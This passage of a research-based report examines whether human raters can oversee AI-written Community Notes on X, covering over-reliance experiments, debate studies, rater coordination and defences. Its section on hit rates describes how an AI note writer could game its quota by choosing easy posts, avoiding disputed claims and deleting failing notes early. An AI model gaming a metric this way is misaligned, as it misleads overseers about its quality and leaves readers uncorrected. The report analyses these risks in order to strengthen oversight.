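| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict probably did worse than random guessing on the sentences that the AI had misjudged. Participants still over-relied on the AI when the confidence score was added to this display, and also when they saw only a verdict with a confidence score. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on these sentences, but by too little to rule out chance.

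Quotations may have been safer because, when the AI finds the right article but misreads it, a person who sees only the article can still reach the right answer. Search results without quotations made little difference (68.7% overall), so most of the benefit probably came from picking out the useful passages.

The assisted groups had read several warnings that the AI could be wrong. Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. On sentences the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Laziness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the over-reliance.

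### What changed with practice

The benefit of AI-found evidence did not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of participants, who now had more practice, unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. On the doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy was now 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

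People from earlier rounds could take part in the experiment that gave 91.3%, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the result. In the later round, sending the doubtful cases to practised people gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. Practice, rather than the evidence, could therefore account for much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, though the rounds are not exactly comparable because they differ in how many people rated each sentence.

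### Other tasks and other kinds of help

The DeepMind experiments covered one task, while *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual searches, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone was 68.9% accurate, and sending doubtful cases to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

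Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. They tested this on 122 questions where the AI was least confident:

| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with the AI's two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| AI's main answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (not significant) |

They describe this pattern as over-reliance, but it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found, because people with help did no worse than people without it when the AI was wrong. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals imply that it is about 12 points with a margin of error of about 14. The unaided group could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the comparison is less clean.

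How people used the suggestions is better evidence of misplaced trust. When the AI's main answer was wrong, 61% of responses still adopted a suggestion. Of those responses, 22.0% were correct, compared with 28.9% of the responses that rejected the suggestions.

Another form of help split each question into parts and asked people about the parts where the AI was unsure. This worked on some tasks but produced no correct answers on the 17 deception questions. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the AI would write questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A tool that audits notes could fail the same way by confirming every statement in a note without checking whether the note answers the post. The Collaborative Notes tool did something similar in the Los Angeles election dispute, when it verified a screenshot but not the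 claim based on it.

Telling raters what to look up may not help them at all. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to investigate. Those who received suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, about the same as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

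Specialists had checked that, for each wrong answer, at least one suggestion could lead a non-expert towards the truth. But the freelancers still had to find and understand the evidence themselves, while the DeepMind assistant had already picked out the passages. The result also suggests that source links may not be enough on specialist subjects, where even a rater with 20 minutes and a search engine may be unable to tell whether a note is right.

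### Why debate sometimes helps

Proponents of debate hope that it is harder to defend a false claim against a capable opponent than to expose it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and took questions from the participant. In others, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random.

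Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Raters in both camps gained about seven points from debate, which is encouraging for Community Notes because its bridging algorithm responds best to improvements shared by both sides.

The comparison depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. When participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half of them gave it up. Across all sessions, participants ended up right 84% of the time with a correct adviser and 37% with an incorrect one. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce higher average accuracy than debate. But debate would still be far better on the claims the adviser got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

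Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technical topics that few people know well. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. The debate group improved significantly, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return towards the average. With roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, the debate group's final accuracy is not clearly higher than the other group's.

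Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people who had read the same debate. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when they counted votes, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when they gave confident people more weight. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This mildly favours X's method of combining separate ratings over a panel that decides by discussion.

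In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, debate did not improve accuracy. Average accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 64.9% with debate, slightly but not significantly below the 67.3% without help. Debate did not mislead people when the AI was wrong or help them when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that participants may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help. Their AI had also not been trained to argue both sides.

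Several differences could explain the mixed results:

- **What the debaters know.** Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments finds that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently when the judge had the same information. Raters on X can open a note's source, though for someone who never does, it might as well be hidden.
- **What debate is competing with.** An adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in earlier experiments with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, in which no adviser has to argue for a falsehood and the debate condition adds a critic.
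- **How people take part.** Participants in the COVID-19 experiment could question the debaters over three rounds, and spent about 11 minutes on each claim. The DeepMind participants read two long, fixed analyses.
- **Which questions people get.** The DeepMind debates were about sentences that the AI itself found doubtful, so there may have been little decisive evidence for either side to use.

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a kind of help closer to what an AI note would need. They had 192 people discuss difficult questions with an AI that was usually right, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had read both sides did significantly better on the questions that the AI got wrong. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so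 it needs repeating, but it fits the estimate from the COVID-19 experiment.

Raters on X sometimes already see a rough kind of debate, because people can submit notes arguing that a post is not misleading. AI writers cannot submit such notes, so when every note on a post comes from an AI, raters see none defending it.

### How far the results apply to X

An AI-written note resembles the most directive form of help in the DeepMind experiments. It gives a conclusion about a post, a brief reason and a link, and the rater decides whether to accept it. The AI label on X works partly as a warning, but the warnings in the experiment did not stop raters from relying too much on the AI.

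The resemblance is limited. DeepMind's paid participants had to work through the sentences they received, while raters on X are volunteers who choose what to rate. Miller and colleagues stress that the programme depends on these volunteers' time and attention. Volunteers can skip a post when they are unsure, and many probably do, since difficult posts attract fewer ratings. Some may know more about their chosen subjects than a paid participant would, and others may choose a subject because they have already taken a side. Raters on X also judge how helpful a note is, whereas the DeepMind participants only had to decide whether a sentence was accurate.

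If X gave its raters an assistant, their average accuracy would be a misleading basis for choosing its design. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes are false, and that a rater performs as the DeepMind participants did on the doubtful sentences. If the assistant gave only quotations, the rater would accept about 18 of the false notes and reject 197 of the accurate ones. If it also gave reasoning and a verdict, the rater would accept about 28 false notes and reject 133 accurate ones. The rater's average accuracy would be higher with the second design because most notes are accurate, even though the rater would accept over 50% more false ones.

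The experiments support giving raters a tool that shows the relevant passage from the linked page, along with quotations from a separate search, and leaves the verdict to them. Volunteers would then not have to search through a long article, but the tool would still influence them through its choice of passages. *Show me the evidence* reports that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not make people over-rely on wrong advice, but warns that selective or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive. A model unrelated to the note's writer should therefore choose the passages, and it should also look for ones that count against the note.

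X could reserve debate for a small number of contested notes. At 11 minutes per rating, the roughly 165,000 ratings that volunteers gave each day up to March 2026 would have taken about 30,000 hours a day. X could also use an AI checker's uncertainty to decide which notes to show raters, as Jain and colleagues did with sentences. That would direct raters to the notes where they are most likely to add something, whereas the R Street Institute's proposal would direct them first to notes by writers with good records. X would also need to include some randomly chosen notes, because a checker can be confident and wrong.

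*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examines Collaborative Notes, a system in which raters can already suggest changes to AI drafts. The same interface could let them ask for the exact passage a statement is based on. Experienced raters might gain little from this, judging by the DeepMind results, though newcomers might gain more.

### Testing raters with planted errors

None of these experiments showed real Community Notes raters AI-written notes with known errors. Li and Bakker's field trial used real raters but had no independent measure of truth. Jain and colleagues had reference labels, but they studied paid participants and did not use notes.

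An experiment could combine the two. Researchers would start with AI notes that specialists had confirmed as accurate and make a false version of each by changing one thing. They might give the wrong year for a video, link to a respectable page that doesn't support the claim, or reverse the meaning by leaving out a fact. Different raters would see the true and false versions, with no help, with quotations, or with a full AI verdict. Researchers would also record whether raters opened the source, and for how long, to see whether they rejected false notes because they had checked them.

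Detecting a fall in approval from 60% to 50% takes about 390 ratings per version if the ratings are independent. Raters who see the same note tend to make the same mistake, so researchers would need more ratings, spread over many notes. Even several thousand would be a small fraction of the programme's supply for one day.

Planting false notes on the live site would be risky, since screenshots of the draft about the Boston protest misled people even though raters had not approved it. X could instead invite contributors to a closed copy of the rating page and tell them beforehand that some notes are tests. The false notes would have to be rare, because raters who expected many of them would probably check more carefully than they normally do. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people grew more resistant to an AI that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

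## Gaming by note writers and by coordinated raters

An AI note writer on X can raise its hit rate without writing better notes by choosing posts where notes are easily approved. Raters can agree in advance how to vote on a note, whatever it contains. X's rules let writers choose which posts to write notes on but forbid coordinated voting.

### What the hit rate rewards

Each AI writer's quota depends on its hit rate, which leaves out notes with few ratings and no verdict. Miller and colleagues explain that X did not want to penalise writers for working on posts that few people see. That aim is reasonable, but it means that a writer loses a lot when raters disagree about its notes and nothing when they ignore them.

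Suppose a writer has 200 counted notes and a hit rate of 20%, which allows it 500 notes a day. It then writes 50 accurate notes on a disputed election claim, and all of them split the raters, as the notes on the Los Angeles vote count did. Its hit rate falls to 16%, which cuts its quota to 260 notes a day. If it had instead written those 50 notes on obscure posts, and they had received hardly any ratings, its quota would have stayed at 500.

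Deleting a failing note early also protects the hit rate, even though X still counts the note as a submission. A writer with 30 Helpful and 20 Not Helpful notes out of 200 has a hit rate of 5% and may write 15 notes a day. If it had deleted ten of the 20 failing notes in time, its hit rate would be 10% and its daily quota 50, even though raters had not judged its notes any more favorably.

Early deletion also weakens the rule that cuts a writer's quota after several Not Helpful verdicts, because the rule counts only notes with a verdict. X could remove the advantage by counting deleted notes as failures, as Miller and colleagues do when they compare writers, but that might discourage early deletion, which saves volunteers' time.

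Quotas apply to accounts, and one operator can run several, as X does. Miller and colleagues say the extra accounts let X test new features and models without disturbing the main system, and X lists these accounts in its public code. A less open operator could use one account for safe posts and another for risky ones, then advertise the first account's success rate. New accounts must pass the entry checks and start with at most ten notes a day, which slows such an operator down, but the quota formula still applies to each account separately.

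### Choosing posts for readers or for the score

Readers often benefit when note writers are selective about which posts they address. In their 2025 proposal, Li and colleagues wanted models to favour posts that would reach many people, that users had flagged, or that were "likely to be misleading", which they described as posts where a note had a strong chance of satisfying the bridging algorithm. Misleading posts often fit that description, but the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count that DiResta traced did not. A writer that learns to avoid such claims increases the share of its notes that satisfy the algorithm but leaves readers without a correction.

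Why a writer declines posts matters more than how often. The bot that Mahadevan runs declines a post if the fact-check it finds covers a related topic instead of the exact claim, which protects readers from a badly supported note. Mahadevan also accepted that covering American politics would probably lower the bot's score, because the aim was to address misinformation before the elections.

Notes on some subjects can both help readers and score well. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* reports that the most active contributor was tied to the company Web3 Antivirus, which used an automated process to publish notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. These warnings could save readers money, and few people of any political persuasion have a reason to defend a scam.

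X could compare writers fairly by occasionally giving them all the same randomly chosen posts and including refusals to write in the results. Miller and colleagues say they are working on a way to compare AI writing techniques directly.

### Raters who vote together

During the 2024 British general election, five contributor accounts repeatedly opposed corrections to tweets by the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and by other accounts tied to the party. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified 84 such tweets, and the five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on them. They also submitted notes saying that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

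The shared wording and timing strongly suggest, but do not prove, that the accounts worked together. Indicator could not establish who was behind them, and one person might have run all five. Their effect is harder to judge. An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets disappeared, but notes often lose Helpful status as more people rate them, and corrections to a party leader during an election would attract opposition anyway. Rerunning X's scoring code without the five accounts' ratings would give a better estimate of their effect. Indicator acknowledges that the group was sometimes right and did not always succeed.

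"No note needed" notes do not prove coordination either, because people also write them independently. Hasan, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, describes a post from the same campaign that falsely alleged that the regulator Ofcom was investigating Channel 4 News. Contributors split between correcting the post and saying it needed no note, so no correction appeared.

In other cases the request to coordinate is on record. The Telegram channel that asked its followers to vote down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy had more than 160,000 subscribers. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other. The appeals do not show how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors or how many voted as asked.

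Evidence about the American left is thinner. The Federalist's *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024) cites a user of a Harris campaign chat server who described a plan for volunteers to block unwelcome notes. The Federalist is a partisan outlet, and its article does not establish that anyone carried out the plan.

X did not answer Indicator's questions about the British accounts or CJR's about the Telegram channels. Its owner, Elon Musk, had said in February 2025 that Community Notes were "being gamed", according to Indicator (2025).

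Truong and colleagues, and Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Gaming Consensus*, find that a small coordinated minority could block helpful notes or promote some weak ones. X says it has deployed a countermeasure.

### Whether any raters are machines

There is no clear public evidence so far that automated accounts rate notes on X. *Hijacking Community Notes*, by ActiveFence, a company that sells online security services, lists automated accounts posing as contributors among manipulators' tactics. It reports that 156 of 2,018 posts promoting a Russian propaganda network had notes, but this figure doesn't show who or what rated them. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes suspected fake accounts that posted against American data centres, which shows that such accounts get onto X, but not that they became raters.

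The closest evidence is about writing notes. CJR found an account that had produced more than 50,000 notes in a year without using the official interface for AI writers. The R Street Institute identifies AI writers in X's files by how they enrolled, so it would count an automated account that joined in the ordinary way as a person. Ordinary contributors normally have to rate notes before they can write any, so such an account has probably rated notes too, though its owner may well have done so by hand.

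The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because X's files record votes but not whether a person or a program cast them. The Oversight Board, which advises Meta on its content policies, warns that AI agents make it easier to create and manage large numbers of accounts.

A real volunteer could also ask a chatbot about every note and copy its answer. X would then record the chatbot's judgement as a human rating. Meta's rule for writing notes leaves a similar gap. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to admit AI note writers, but contributors may use AI to help them write as long as a person submits the note.

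### How X defends the ratings

The first defence is to restrict who can become a contributor. A representative of X told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that contributors need a verified phone number and an account in good standing that is at least six months old. These requirements make it slower and more expensive to create raters in bulk. But one person can control several phones, so verified numbers don't prove that each account belongs to a different person.

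X's algorithm drops raters whose votes too often differ from a note's eventual outcome. According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, a rating generally counts towards a rater's record only if it was made before the note got its first verdict, so nobody can build a good record by copying a visible result. The documentation presents this filter partly as protection against manipulation. The filter is better at removing careless or openly disruptive raters than at showing that raters are independent, since people who vote together can all have good records.

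X also looks for groups of raters whose votes coincide unusually often. But sincere people with similar opinions, who follow the same accounts and read the same news, also tend to vote alike. A detector strict enough to catch small groups would exclude some of these people too. In the British case, the identical wording was stronger evidence of coordination than the similar votes.

Another defence is to delay notes. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, report that the system can hold back a provisionally approved note to gather more ratings, which gives people outside an organised group time to vote. But Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, so delaying a good note loses some of that reduction. Delay also does little against a campaign to remove a note that X already displays. On Meta's platforms, a note's status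 can change for two weeks after raters first agree, and the Oversight Board worries that organised groups could use that time to hide accurate notes.

Random selection could offer stronger protection, but X uses it mainly to admit contributors. Its representative described a "fair and randomized process" that admits new contributors every week. This makes it harder for a group to enrol all its members at once. Once admitted, contributors choose which notes to rate, so a note's raters are not a random sample.

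When raters choose their own notes, a coordinated group of 50 can all rate the same one. If X instead chose ten raters at random from the roughly 605,000 people active each month, the group would have a member on only about one panel in 1,200. X already sends contributors notifications asking them to rate notes, so it could invite a random few to rate each important note and compare their verdict with the volunteers'. Some of those invited would know little about the subject or ignore the request, so this would work better as a check on the existing panel than as a replacement for it.

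Random panels would also help when raters aren't coordinating, because they would reduce the influence of the small minority who supply many of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* finds that the concentration of ratings among this minority increased over time before levelling off.

### Openness helps both auditors and manipulators

X says its public code and data let anyone audit the programme, and outsiders have used them to track the growth of AI writing and to test the algorithm's weaknesses. ISD says it could analyse Community Notes only because of this openness.

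The same material can help someone who wants to influence the ratings. X bans coordinated manipulation and releases ratings with a 48-hour delay. The delay makes it harder to follow a vote as it happens, but it also means researchers may not see a suspicious pattern until most of a post's audience has already seen the post.

Closed systems can look safer because outsiders cannot examine them. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had detected no coordinated gaming of its notes, but it had not yet released the data researchers would need to check this. It says it plans to publish files comparable to X's. Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* also criticises both Meta and TikTok for copying X's programme without its open data.

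For oversight, openness is worth the risk, because a determined manipulator can learn a good deal by trial and error without the files, while outside researchers have no comparable substitute for them. X could keep some details private, such as the exact thresholds at which it flags a group of raters, without hiding the notes, the votes or the basic scoring method.

Contributors appear under pseudonyms in the public files, so researchers can see that five accounts voted alike but not whether they belong to five people or one. X has phone numbers and other account information that could help determine this. An independent auditor with confidential access could investigate a random sample of raters, then publish an estimate of how many are separate people and how many accounts X has removed for coordination.

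X defends AI-written notes by saying that only people decide which ones appear. But if one person controls five rater accounts, the five votes reflect only one person's judgement, and if volunteers copy a chatbot's verdicts, AI is in effect approving notes by AI. The defence is therefore only as strong as the evidence that raters are human and independent. For outsiders, that evidence is still mostly a phone number, an account's age and X's own assurances.
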